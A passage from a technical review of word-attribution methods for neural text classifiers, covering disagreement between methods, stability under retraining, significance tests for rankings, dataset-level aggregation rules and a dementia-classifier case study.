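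Their test of faithfulness uses translations instead of masks. They trained two multilingual models, including a version of BERT, to compare sentence pairs in English. They scored the words of an English text and of its Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations, matched the words across languages, and computed Spearman's correlation between the scores of matching words. A faithful method should give matching words similar ranks, because the model receives much the same input. They also measured plausibility by comparing word rankings in e-SNLI texts with the words annotators marked. The table gives the results for explanations of the model's top score.

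| Method | Translations, mean | Translations, norm | Annotators, mean | Annotators, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (absolute values) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Activation | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

In the translation test, gradient times input was nearly the worst method when it used the mean and the best when it used the norm. Averaging the gradient also did far worse than taking its norm in the planted-token tests on BERT.

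The last row is a reason to doubt the translation test. The activation method uses the size of a layer's outputs, so it would give the same ranking whichever class the user wants to explain. It still scored 0.70, close to the best result. Rankings can be consistent across languages because certain kinds of word always get large values, whatever their effect on the prediction. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method is faithful, although a faithful method does need to be consistent.

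#### The output being explained

Zaman and Belinkov also explained the loss for the correct label instead of the top score. For gradient methods this made little difference, for example 0.7202 against 0.7208 for gradient times input with the norm. If the top score is a probability $p$ and the model's prediction is correct, the mathematics predicts this, because the loss is $-\log p$ and

$$\nabla(-\log p) = -\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p$$

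Taking the gradient of the loss instead of the probability multiplies every token's gradient within a text by the same negative number. This leaves a ranking by norm unchanged but reverses a signed ranking. Sorting loss attributions from highest to lowest without changing the sign therefore puts the words that hurt the prediction first.

Integrated gradients has no such guarantee, since $1/p$ changes along the path. Its result with the norm fell from 0.61 to 0.56 when the loss replaced the top score. Changing from the logit to the probability can matter for the same reason, as it did in the planted-token tests with a mask baseline and in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* Two people can therefore get different top words from the same method and model because their software explains different outputs by default.

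### What disagreement means

On one view, disagreement between methods is a sign of error, because a model computes its output in one way and at most one of two conflicting accounts of it can be right. Krishna and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that more complex models make it harder for methods to find "the true explanation", so each method may produce a different false one. Jain and Wallace's argument about attention also relies on this view.

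Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of the disagreement arises because methods measure different things. In one of their examples, a model predicts the sum of several terms, one of which is a feature $X_2$ with an average value of 2. When $X_2$ is 2, three methods correctly give it different scores. The gradient is 1 because the output changes by 1 for each unit of $X_2$. Gradient times input gives 2 because the feature adds 2 compared with a value of zero. Integrated gradients with the average as its baseline gives 0 because the feature adds nothing compared with an average case.

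In a linear model, the score of feature $i$ with weight $\beta_i$ and baseline $b_i$ is

$$\beta_i(x_i - b_i)$$

Changing the baseline shifts this feature's score by the same amount in every case, so its scores under the two baselines are perfectly correlated across cases. The order of the features within one case can still change, as it did in the toy classifier. Koenen and Wright found a similar pattern on COMPAS. The rankings for individual defendants disagreed, as Krishna and colleagues had reported, but each feature's scores from different methods, apart from the plain gradient methods, were highly correlated across defendants. Tabular data like theirs have natural reference values, such as an average age. Words have no obvious equivalent, so the choice of baseline is probably even more arbitrary for text.

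Attribution methods can disagree on text even when they estimate the same quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate SHAP values, yet Neely and colleagues found a $\tau$ of 0.04 between them for DistilBERT on film-review sentences, so at least one of them must estimate those values poorly in that setting. On the LSTM, the two methods had a $\tau$ of 0.81, which suggests that the approximations work much better on the simpler model. By contrast, the gradient norm and gradient times input would disagree even if both were computed perfectly, because they measure different things.

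Some inputs may also have no single correct ranking. If a word in one sentence contradicts a word in another, there may be no fact about which word is more important. Neely and colleagues argue that several rankings can be equally faithful in such cases, and that agreement scores then make sound methods look bad.

### Why agreement is not evidence of faithfulness

Two methods can agree because they calculate importance in similar ways. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP had a $\tau$ of 0.97 on the LSTM, mostly because Grad-SHAP is built on integrated gradients. LIME and SHAP both run the model on texts with missing words, so if the model behaves unusually on such texts, both methods' results may have the same error.

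The planted-token tests on BERT show that attribution methods can share an error. In short film reviews, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both usually missed the single planted token, while the gradient norm nearly always found it. A majority vote among the three would have gone against the gradient norm, even though it was correct.

Kamp and colleagues (2024) cautiously argue that a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be unfaithful, because in science a finding is more likely to be correct if different methods confirm it. They speculate that gradient times input and integrated gradients were therefore among the less faithful methods in their study. The planted-token results for gradient times input support this speculation for BERT, but on the LSTM, gradient times input was better than the gradient norm in most settings. The argument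 also requires methods that make independent mistakes, and Kamp and colleagues admit that assembling such a group is not simple.

Changing the model can also raise agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the developer can control how much explanations disagree. This could help someone building a new model who wants consistent explanations, but not a developer who wants to know which words an existing classifier relied on.

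### Combining several methods

If methods make different mistakes, averaging them should cancel some of the error. Suppose $m$ methods estimate the same quantity, each with errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two methods' errors have correlation $r$. The error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (m-1)\,r}{m}}$$

If four methods have independent errors, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error to half of $\sigma$. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of $r = 0.8$, it only falls to $0.92\,\sigma$, so the three additional methods bring almost no benefit. Four gradient methods that share a backward pass are probably closer to the correlated case. Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the methods share, such as a wrong sign caused by layer normalisation.

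Combining methods requires putting their scores on a common scale. LIME coefficients, gradient norms and SHAP values have different units, so averaging raw scores lets the method with the largest numbers dominate. Averaging ranks avoids this but discards how far apart the scores were. Some schemes give more weight to features on which the methods agree. Aswani and Shetty describe one by Roy and colleagues that combines LIME and SHAP for software defect prediction. Such schemes always reduce disagreement, even when the methods agree on the wrong features.

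Averaging ranks makes least sense when the methods measure different things. Suppose "eastwood" ranks 1st of 20 words by the gradient norm and by LIME, 10th by integrated gradients and 20th by gradient times input. Its average rank is 8, which would leave it out of a top-five list even though two of the four methods rank it first. The average measures neither sensitivity nor contribution, and it hides a disagreement that might have led a developer to investigate.

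Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people judge which explanations match human intuition for the task. This favors plausible explanations, so it has the same weakness as the choices in Krishna and colleagues' survey. A developer checking whether a model relies on shortcuts could instead pool the top words from every method and test each one by removing or replacing it. With the top ten words from each of four methods, this takes at most 40 extra runs of the model per text.

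## Tests of stability under retraining, resampling and tampering

The agreement studies compared methods on the same model and text. Even with a single method, the list of top words can change when a developer retrains the model, scores a different sample of texts, or deliberately alters the model, even if the predictions hardly change.

### Retraining the same classifier

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classifier added two new layers to a pretrained encoder, which was BERT, RoBERTa or a smaller version of one of them. Only the new layers had random starting weights, and training changed at most the last two layers of the encoder. The classifiers were trained on financial headlines, SST2, IMDB and short biographies of people in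 28 professions. The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts.

For texts on which the two models agreed, the researchers compared each model's top 25% of tokens using Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number on either list. In one film-review sentence that both models classified as positive, the first model's list was "at", "yarn", "movie", "substance", "rather" and "coloring". The second model's list was "at", "yarn", "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". The lists share two of ten tokens, an overlap of 20%. Two random lists would overlap by about 14%.

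They also built an "untrained" model by replacing the weights of the first classifier's top two layers with random numbers. A ranking that reflects what the classifier learned should be very different for this model.

A second measure, infidelity, is the share of tokens one has to hide, starting from the top of the ranking, before the prediction changes. Lower scores are better. The table gives overlaps averaged over all 16 combinations of model and data set, and infidelity scores for BERT on SST2.

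| Method | Overlap, two trained models | Overlap, trained and untrained | Infidelity, trained | Infidelity, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% | 50% | 42% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% | 46% | 41% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% | 38% | 43% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% | 22% | 26% |
| Random scores | – | – | 61% | 49% |

The overlap percentages between trained models understate how many tokens their lists share. Two lists of equal length with a 68% overlap have about 81% of their tokens in common, and two with a 56% overlap have about 72%. After retraining, a reader of the top quarter of the list would therefore see mostly the same words, with one in four or five replaced.

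The comparison with the untrained model is more troubling for the gradient norm. Its rankings for a trained and an untrained classifier were as similar as its rankings for two trained classifiers. Much of the ranking therefore seems to come from the encoder and the text, and little from what the classifier learned about the task. However, the untrained model kept the first classifier's exact encoder, while the second trained classifier could differ in the last two layers, which raises the overlap with the untrained model. Training can also change the gradient norm's ranking, since planted tokens rose to the top in the tests on BERT. The similarity probably concerns ordinary words, which those tests didn't check. SHAP's rankings overlapped by 65% for the two trained classifiers, but only 29% for the trained and untrained ones.

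All the methods beat random scores on the untrained model, which Zafar and colleagues also count as a failure. This is doubtful, because a classifier with random top layers still computes an output that depends on some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words. The result does mean, however, that a low infidelity score is no evidence that a ranking reflects anything the model learned from its training data.

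All these gradient scores use the L2 norm. Using the dot product with the embedding instead raised infidelity in 46 of 48 comparisons. For BERT on SST2, gradient times input had an infidelity of 62%, about the same as random scores.

### Whether the method or the model changed

The retraining test assumes that models with the same predictions should get the same attributions. This assumption comes from implementation invariance, a principle that applies to models with identical outputs on every possible input. Two classifiers that agree on 95% of test labels do not meet this condition, and their logits and their outputs on texts with missing words may also differ.

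Suppose every favourable review in the training data contains both "superb" and "moving", and no unfavourable review contains either. One model might add 2 to the logit for "superb" and nothing for "moving", while a retrained copy does the reverse. Both models would label every training review correctly, but a perfectly faithful attribution method would rank a different word first for each. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as one possible cause of their results.

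Later experiments support the idea that stability depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a classifier for each task, each with a different random seed, and kept a subset whose accuracy did not differ significantly. They scored words with a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which gives the same scores every time it is run on the same model, so any instability had to come from differences between the models. They measured stability as the correlation between one model's scores for a text and the average scores of the other models.

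In the easiest task, ten-word sentences contained the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. All the models were perfectly accurate, and their attribution scores were nearly identical. The researchers then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation between the models' scores for that class fell to about 0.7, because an attribution method cannot score a word that isn't in the text. On real texts, scores were more stable for sorting paper abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion. The abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary may explain this, but the two tasks also differed in language, text length and model.

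The near-perfect result is little evidence that the lower ranks are stable. If two models give the same word a score of 1 and the other nine words random scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, the models' scores still have a correlation of about 0.98.

Attributions can also vary between retrained copies of a speech model. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained wav2vec2 nine times on each of several tasks. The copies were about 99% accurate or better. For each attribution method, the researchers measured how much the copies agreed on the most important 20% of the audio signal, where chance agreement would be about 20%. Agreement was below 60% for most methods and tasks. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, and LIME was often barely above chance.

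Agreement rose sharply when the methods silenced whole spoken words instead of tiny slices of sound, but only for recognising spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. It stayed low for identifying the speaker or the speaker's gender, where the cues run through the whole recording. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume that copies of the same pretrained model with the same high accuracy should rely on similar features. The low agreement on speaker and gender could mean that the methods are unreliable or that this assumption is false.

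Varying the random seeds of the model and the attribution method separately can show which one makes feature scores unstable. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) did this with networks trained on data from online courses. Changing the model's seed changed the scores a lot, while changing the method's seed changed them much less, and hardly at all for two courses. Explanations can differ even more between types of model. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), decision trees and linear models can give structurally different explanations even for people they classify identically.

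This evidence doesn't prove that each ranking was correct for its own model. A more direct check would hide the first model's top words from both models. If this damages the first model's prediction much more than the second's, the models use different words. If the damage is equal, at least one of the rankings is wrong.

Instability under retraining matters little to a developer examining one deployed classifier. Someone who wants to know which words matter for the task, or what next month's version of the classifier will rely on, should train several copies and see which words stay near the top of the ranking.

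### Scoring whole sentences

In *More Than Words*, several of the same researchers tried to make rankings steadier by scoring sentences instead of tokens. They repeated both tests on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. SHAP can treat a sentence as one feature by removing all of it at once.

Two trained BERT models had the same top quarter of sentences in 53% of film reviews, but never the same top quarter of tokens. Ranking sentences instead of tokens raised the median overlap by 5 to 22 percentage points on film reviews and 9 to 17 on medical abstracts, depending on the model. It lowered the overlap by 4 to 25 points on Wikipedia articles, where the task was to spot promotional writing.

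Sentence rankings appear to do even better than token rankings in the comparison with untrained models, but much of the difference comes from the small number of sentences in each review. The top sentences of the trained and untrained models did not overlap in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for the top tokens. In a review with eight sentences, two random top-two lists have no overlap 54% of the time, whereas in a review with 200 tokens, two random top-50 lists almost always share at least one token. The 49% is therefore about what unrelated rankings would produce, but the gap between 49% and 8% doesn't measure how much better sentences do on this test.

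Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens also reduces SHAP's own sampling error. The researchers ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text and measured the overlap between runs. For BERT on film reviews, the overlap was typically 62 percentage points higher with sentences. Since overlap cannot exceed 100%, the token lists from two runs typically overlapped by 38% or less. Sentences do better because a review with ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, and the software tested about 2,070 damaged copies, enough to cover every subset. Adding up token scores to get sentence scores does not bring this benefit, and the sums often varied more than the token scores.

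The 38% is hard to reconcile with the earlier study, in which SHAP's token lists for two different BERT models overlapped by 68% on film reviews. Two runs on one model should agree at least as well as runs on two models. One guess is that the software drew the same random subsets for both models, which would give their rankings similar sampling errors and make the 68% overstate the agreement.

Sentence scores are also less specific than token scores. If a model relies on the name "eastwood", a sentence ranking can identify the sentence that contains it but not the name itself. People labelled 87% of film reviews correctly without highlights, 84% with highlighted sentences and 80% with highlighted tokens. On Wikipedia articles, the figures were 62%, 65% and 61%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

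### Removing an unimportant word

Even with one model and one method, removing a word from the text can abruptly change a ranking. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the lowest-ranked word from an input, stopping just before the prediction changed, so the remaining words should be the important ones. The researchers tested models for answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about images.

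The method usually left only one or two words. For a passage about the inventor Nikola Tesla, it reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 80.6 on the passage questions when they saw the full question and 31.7 when they saw the reduced one. They had little or no preference between a reduced question and one with random words removed.

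The ranking also shifted as the lowest-ranked word was removed at each step from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" By leave-one-out scores, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

A small invented function shows how this can happen without any error in the scores. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, and let the output be

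$$f = 2ab + 2c(1-b)$$

Suppose a model outputs 2 when the words $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all present. Removing $a$ lowers the output to 0, while removing $b$ or $c$ changes nothing, so $a$ ranks first and the other two tie for last. Once $b$ is removed, the output is 2 if $c$ is present and 0 if it is not, so $c$ ranks first and $a$ has no effect. Removing $b$ therefore changes which of the other words matters, even though $b$ itself had a score of zero. Feng and colleagues use the term second-order sensitivity for cases where removing a word hardly moves the output but changes the effects of the other words.

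A ranking therefore describes the complete text, and removing a low-scoring word can change the rest of the list. Some masking tests allow for this by recomputing the scores after each step. The researchers also trained the models further to be uncertain about the reduced inputs. The average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy on normal questions did not suffer. The extra training makes the remaining words more sensible to a reader, but it also changes the model under study.

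*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) starts from the words an explanation selects and estimates how often the prediction stays the same when a few more words are added at random. In one of its examples, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same features but had very different stability rates.

### Confidence in the order of two words

Every average over a finite sample has a margin of error, and so does the order of two averages. Suppose "tedious" and "slow" each occur 100 times in a set of reviews. The scores of "tedious" average 0.50 and those of "slow" average 0.45, and both have a standard deviation of 0.30. If $m$ is a word's average, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of occurrences, the gap measured in standard errors is

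$$z = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}} = \frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0009}} \approx 1.18$$

The gap is smaller than the 1.96 standard errors required by the usual 5% standard, so the data don't establish which word ranks higher. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.03 to 0.13. Even if "tedious" really is ahead by 0.05, a new sample of the same size would reverse the order about 12% of the time.

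Solving for the number of occurrences gives the sample that would settle the order, if the estimates are right:

$$n = \Big(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\Big)^2 (0.30^2 + 0.30^2) \approx 277$$

Halving the gap between the words quadruples this number to about 1,100. Words in the middle of a long ranking often have nearly equal averages, so their exact order usually means little.

Testing one pair of words is simple, but a ranking of 200 words has 19,900 pairs, and standard corrections for so many tests make it hard to confirm any difference. Random errors also help decide which word comes first. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use tests that account for this effect. Their procedure checks whether the first feature beats all the others, then whether the second beats all those below it, and so on until a test fails. If it stops after three successes,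 the top three are in the right order with a probability of at least 95%, or whatever level the user chose. A second procedure checks only whether the top $k$ features are the right ones, in any order.

If the strongest competitor is the runner-up, the test for first place is the calculation above, including the threshold of 1.96. The researchers tested the procedures on SHAP scores for neural networks trained on five tabular datasets. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits, but the procedures could confirm only a few ranks. On a dataset of credit applicants with 20 features, the test at the 5% level could not confirm even the first-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. Texts have many more features, so SHAP rankings of words are probably harder to confirm with the same number of damaged copies.

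Goldwasser and Hooker also propose algorithms that keep sampling until the top $k$ passes the test. One concentrates on the pairs whose order is unclear. On census data, it needed only the initial 100 samples for marital status, which scored far above the rest, and many more for occupation, whose scores varied more.

A significance test accounts only for sampling error. It cannot detect a wrong sign or an unsuitable baseline, and with enough occurrences it would confirm a ranking by mean absolute score even if noise alone produced that ranking. The test also assumes that scores are independent, but ten occurrences of "tedious" in one review provide less information than ten in separate reviews. A simple remedy is to bootstrap whole reviews, which means drawing them at random with replacement, recomputing the ranking each time, and counting how often each word stays in the top ten.

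*φ-Table* proposes a table that reports more than the order of features. It picks the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a weighted sum of them to the model's outputs. For each feature, the table gives the SHAP importance and rank, a coefficient whose sign shows the direction of the effect, and a confidence interval for that coefficient. For the table as a whole, it reports how well the weighted sum reproduces the model and how stable the coefficients are under bootstrap resampling.

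The extra columns sometimes show that a ranking is less reliable than it looks. In a model of bicycle rentals, the intervals for 36% of the top features included zero, so their direction was unclear, and the weighted sum captured only 40% of the variation in the model's output. In a model of a power plant's output, every top feature had a clear direction and the sum captured 98%. In a model of California house prices, the sum captured 78%, but the coefficients varied a lot between bootstrap samples.

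The table gives intervals for the coefficients but doesn't show whether the third feature really outranks the fourth, which may be what a reader of rankings most wants to know. The intervals also don't account for the same data having been used to select the features. The experiments covered only regression on tabular data, so a version for text would need testing.

### Explanations altered on purpose

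Tampering, unlike retraining or resampling, changes a ranking deliberately. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a developer with full access to a model can alter it so that gradient-based explanations mislead while its predictions stay nearly the same. The altered BERT models gave the same answer as the originals for 99% of film-review sentences and 98% of sentence pairs, and their accuracy hardly changed.

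The researchers altered the model to make stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of", look important. For film reviews, the top word by the absolute value of gradient times input was a stop word in 14% of sentences before the change and 97% after it. With SmoothGrad, the share rose from 13% to 96%. With integrated gradients, it stayed at 10%, although a stronger alteration raised it to 47%. The alteration also worked on an LSTM.

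The most worrying example is a classifier that reads a biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or a physician. The researchers trained it on data in which female surgeons and male physicians were rare, so it learned to rely on gender. In the original model, gradient times input gave pronouns such as "he" and "her" scores 15% above the average for all tokens. After the researchers altered the model, those scores fell to 56% below average, so a reader of the ranking would have concluded that gender hardly mattered. With integrated gradients, the pronouns' scores were 43% above average before the alteration and 54% above average after it.

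Wang and colleagues say integrated gradients are resistant because of implementation invariance, but plain gradients have this property too, since identical functions have identical slopes. A more likely reason is that the scores of integrated gradients must add up to the actual change in output, so steep slopes at the text that don't change the output affect the scores less.

LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, so misleading gradients don't affect them. But in 2020, Slack and colleagues built models that mislead both methods. It is unclear whether one model could mislead every method at once, so Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible.

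An auditor can't treat disagreement between attribution methods as a reliable sign of tampering, because the methods often disagree on models that nobody has altered. If the auditor retrains the model to remove possible tampering and the explanation changes, it's still unclear whether the original explanation was misleading or retraining changed which words the model uses.

In an audit, a ranking that shows no reliance on gender is weak evidence that the model ignores gender, especially if the developer supplied the ranking or had a reason to hide a bias. A ranking with pronouns near the top is more credible, since few developers would fake a bias in their own product. In either case, an auditor who is allowed to run the model on their own texts can test it directly by changing "he" to "she" in a set of biographies and counting how many predictions change. A developer who publishes only explanations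 does not give auditors this access.

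## Case studies of word rankings computed over whole datasets

Most of the tests so far ranked the words of one text at a time. Developers who want an overview of a model usually combine the scores into one ranking for a whole dataset. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues point out in *Summarize with Caution* that many common tools do this by averaging absolute scores, although the underlying methods were not designed to describe a model as a whole.

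### Rules for merging the scores

Let $S_c(w)$ be the sum of the absolute scores of word $w$ in the texts that the model put in class $c$. The simplest rules rank words by this sum, or by the sum divided by the number of occurrences. For LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues used the square root of the sum, which ranks words in the same order as the sum and so favours common words just as much.

A more elaborate rule, which van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) proposed in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, gives less credit to words that matter for several classes. It first works out how a word's importance is spread over the classes:

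$$p_c = \frac{\sqrt{S_c(w)}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{S_{c'}(w)}}, \qquad H_w = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy $H_w$ is zero if the word matters for only one class and highest if it matters equally for all of them. The rule then shrinks the root of the sum according to the entropy, where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the vocabulary:

$$G(w,c) = \Big(1 - \frac{H_w - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\Big)\sqrt{S_c(w)}$$

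Suppose "but" has a sum of 100 in favourable reviews and 100 in unfavourable ones, while "superb" has sums of 64 and 1. If words are scored by the square root of the sum, "but" leads the favourable list with 10, ahead of "superb" with 8. The rule lowers the score of "but" to 0 because its importance is split evenly between the two classes, which gives it the highest possible entropy. "Superb" keeps about half of its score and ends at 4.0.

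This is useful for keyword lists, but it removes words like "not" and "but" even if the model relies on them in every class. The word with the highest entropy in the vocabulary always gets a score of exactly zero, however important it is.

### Common words and accumulated noise

*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* compares these rules on scores from Anchor, a method from the inventors of LIME. Anchor keeps one word of a text fixed, replaces random selections of the others with words that a small language model suggests, and measures how often the classifier's label stays the same. If it stays the same often enough to exceed a threshold, the word is an anchor. By this definition, even "the" can be an anchor if almost any replacement leaves the text's label unchanged.

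A single occurrence of "the" is rarely marked as an anchor by accident, but the word occurs so often that these marks add up when words are ranked by the root of the sum. Ranking by the average instead favors rare words, since a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible score. In a set of toy reviews, the top ten words for one class by the root of the sum included "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was". The top ten by the average included "narrower", "tipping", "mouths" and "files".

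The researchers' remedy treats anchor marks as a mixture. A share $\alpha$ of them is real, and the rest fall on words at the rate at which those words occur as non-anchors. With $A^+$ for the number of times a word was an anchor and $A^-$ for the number of times it was not, the estimated share of a word among the real anchors is

$$\tilde q(w) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^+(w')} - \Big(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\Big)\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{w'} A^-(w')}$$

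The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the score is twice the word's share of the anchors minus its share of the non-anchors. Here are three words with invented counts, in a class with 1,000 anchors and 100,000 non-anchors:

| Word | Anchor | Not an anchor | Root of sum | Average | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 30 | 5,000 | 5.5 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| broke | 20 | 30 | 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
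| narrower | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

Only the corrected score ranks "broke" first. In a set of tweets about the coronavirus, ranking by the root of the sum put "corona" and "co" (probably part of shortened web links) among the top 20 words for the positive class. The correction moved both below 750th place.

The correction is only partial, however. If "the" made up 5% of the anchors and 5% of the non-anchors, it would be marked as often as chance predicts, yet its score would be 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, the highest in the table. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a word scores zero only when its share of the anchors is half its share of the non-anchors. This may be why "it" and "would" stayed in the corrected top ten for the toy reviews. For the timed experiments, the researchers also removed stop words and words that occurred fewer than five times.

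#### Tests of the lists

To test a list, the researchers removed its top 20 words one after another from all the texts of a class and averaged the drop in the class's probability. The corrected score, the root of the sum and the entropy rule did about equally well. Anchors rarely appeared in more than one class, so the entropy was low for most words and the entropy rule had little effect. The average did worst, although van der Linden and colleagues had found it the best rule for two-class tasks.

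A difference between the two tests could explain the conflict. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words that each text contained, so every text lost the same number of words. The later test left a text unchanged if it contained none of the 20 words. In that test, removing a word that occurs in 10 of 10,000 texts can lower the average probability by at most 0.001, even if the word decides the label in all ten. The later test therefore suits a developer who wants to know what drives most predictions, but it would miss a rare shortcut.

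The researchers also tested single words by writing short sentences around words from the corrected list and appending them to every text with the opposite label. Appending "It is just a small item" lowered accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% for "It is just a usual item". "People should support others more" lowered it by 62%, and the same sentence with "back" instead of "support" lowered it by 1%. These words affect the model, but the test does not show that the correction ranks words better, because "support" also ranks twelfth by the root of the sum, and the researchers chose the sentences and substitutes by hand.

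Because Anchor is slow, it was also run with faster, less precise settings. The resulting lists shared about 80% of their top 20 words with the original list, and their removal scores were generally similar. About four of the top 20 words therefore depended on the settings, even though the settings made little difference to the quality of the list.

### Merging words into topics

*TopEx* uses SHAP values to compare two models trained on the same task. In its experiments, each word's score is its mean absolute SHAP value, so "tasty", with values of 0.73 and 1.29, scores 1.01. To keep the word lists short, *TopEx* groups words into topics such as travel or dining. A topic's score is the sum of its words' scores, each multiplied by how strongly the word belongs to the topic.

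Each word's score is an average over its occurrences, so a word that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs a thousand times. Absolute scores cannot cancel each other out when summed, so a topic with many rare words can have a large total from noise alone.

The experiments compared DistilRoBERTa, a small relative of BERT, with GPT-2 on restaurant and business reviews. For five-star reviews, the top topic was "atmosphere" for DistilRoBERTa (0.065, ahead of "review" at 0.056) and "review" for GPT-2 (0.0618, ahead of "atmosphere" at 0.0610). The results include no margin of error or comparison between training runs. GPT-2's top two topics differ by only 0.0008, so retraining could easily reverse their order.

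The paper also describes a variant that sums the signed scores within each topic and text before taking absolute values. If a review contains "tasty" with a score of +1 and "bland" with −1, the food topic gets 2 by the first method and 0 by the variant. The variant preserves SHAP's property that the scores in a text add up to the model's output, but a topic whose words have opposing scores can look irrelevant.

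### Signed and absolute lists for a dementia classifier

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, published signed and absolute means side by side, so their lists show how the choice between them affects the rankings. They studied classifiers that read a transcript of someone describing a picture and predict whether the speaker has dementia. The picture, "Cookie Theft", shows children taking cookies from a kitchen cabinet, and doctors often use it to test speech.

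The main model in one study of dementia detection puts a patient's transcript into a template that ends with a statement about the diagnosis, and BERT predicts the masked diagnosis. The researchers trained the model five times with different random seeds and tested it on 48 transcripts, half of them from people with dementia. They used integrated gradients to score each word's contribution to the predicted probability of dementia and averaged the scores over all five models. They kept the 163 words that had at least ten occurrences and appeared in an average of at least five transcripts per model.

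The table shows some of the words with the largest signed means. It gives the number of uses per model because the published totals count the same 48 transcripts five times.

| Word | Uses | Signed mean | Mean absolute | Standard deviation of signed mean across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach | 11 | 0.254 | 0.337 | 0.190 |
| out | 48 | 0.183 | 0.234 | 0.157 |
| something | 5 | 0.183 | 0.257 | 0.095 |
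| anything | 8 | 0.126 | 0.158 | 0.081 |
| cookies | 30 | 0.113 | 0.298 | 0.191 |
| okay | 12 | −0.518 | 0.578 | 0.372 |
| lid | 8 | −0.140 | 0.146 | 0.047 |
| uh | 127 | −0.078 | 0.117 | 0.024 |

The first five rows are the five words that most support a prediction of dementia by signed mean. Sorting the same five by mean absolute score moves "cookies" from fifth to second and "out" from second to fourth. The signed mean is a word's average upward push on the probability minus its average downward push, while the mean absolute score is the sum of the two. "Out" and "cookies" have almost the same average upward push per use, 0.208 and 0.206, but the average downward push is only 0.025 for "out" and 0.093 for "cookies".

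"Okay" has the largest mean absolute score of all 163 words, but it is missing from the list of words that support a dementia prediction because it counts strongly against one.

The middle half of the 163 words have signed means between −0.017 and 0.015, while the median of the words' mean absolute scores is 0.054. Positive and negative scores therefore nearly cancel for a typical word, which could be a real effect of context or only noise.

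#### How much the order depends on the models and the method

The standard deviations in the last column of the table are large compared with the signed means. The standard error of an average over five models is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt5$, and the mean has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. "Okay" (3.1 standard errors) and "reach" (3.0) just pass, "out" (2.6) just fails, and "cookies" (1.3) falls far short. "Uh" (7.2) and "lid" (6.6) pass most clearly, although they rank much lower. This calculation covers only the variation between models. With 48 transcripts, the choice of speakers adds more uncertainty, and the third-place rank of "something" is based on only five uses.

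Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also ran Partition SHAP, which scores groups of neighbouring tokens, on one of the five models. They compared it with integrated gradients on the 20 words with the most extreme signed means, ten from each end. Only 11 words had the same direction under both methods, when chance alone would give 10 on average. "Cookies", for example, counts towards dementia under integrated gradients and against it under SHAP. The rank correlation was 0.362, and two unrelated rankings of 20 words would have a correlation at least that far from zero about 12% of the time.

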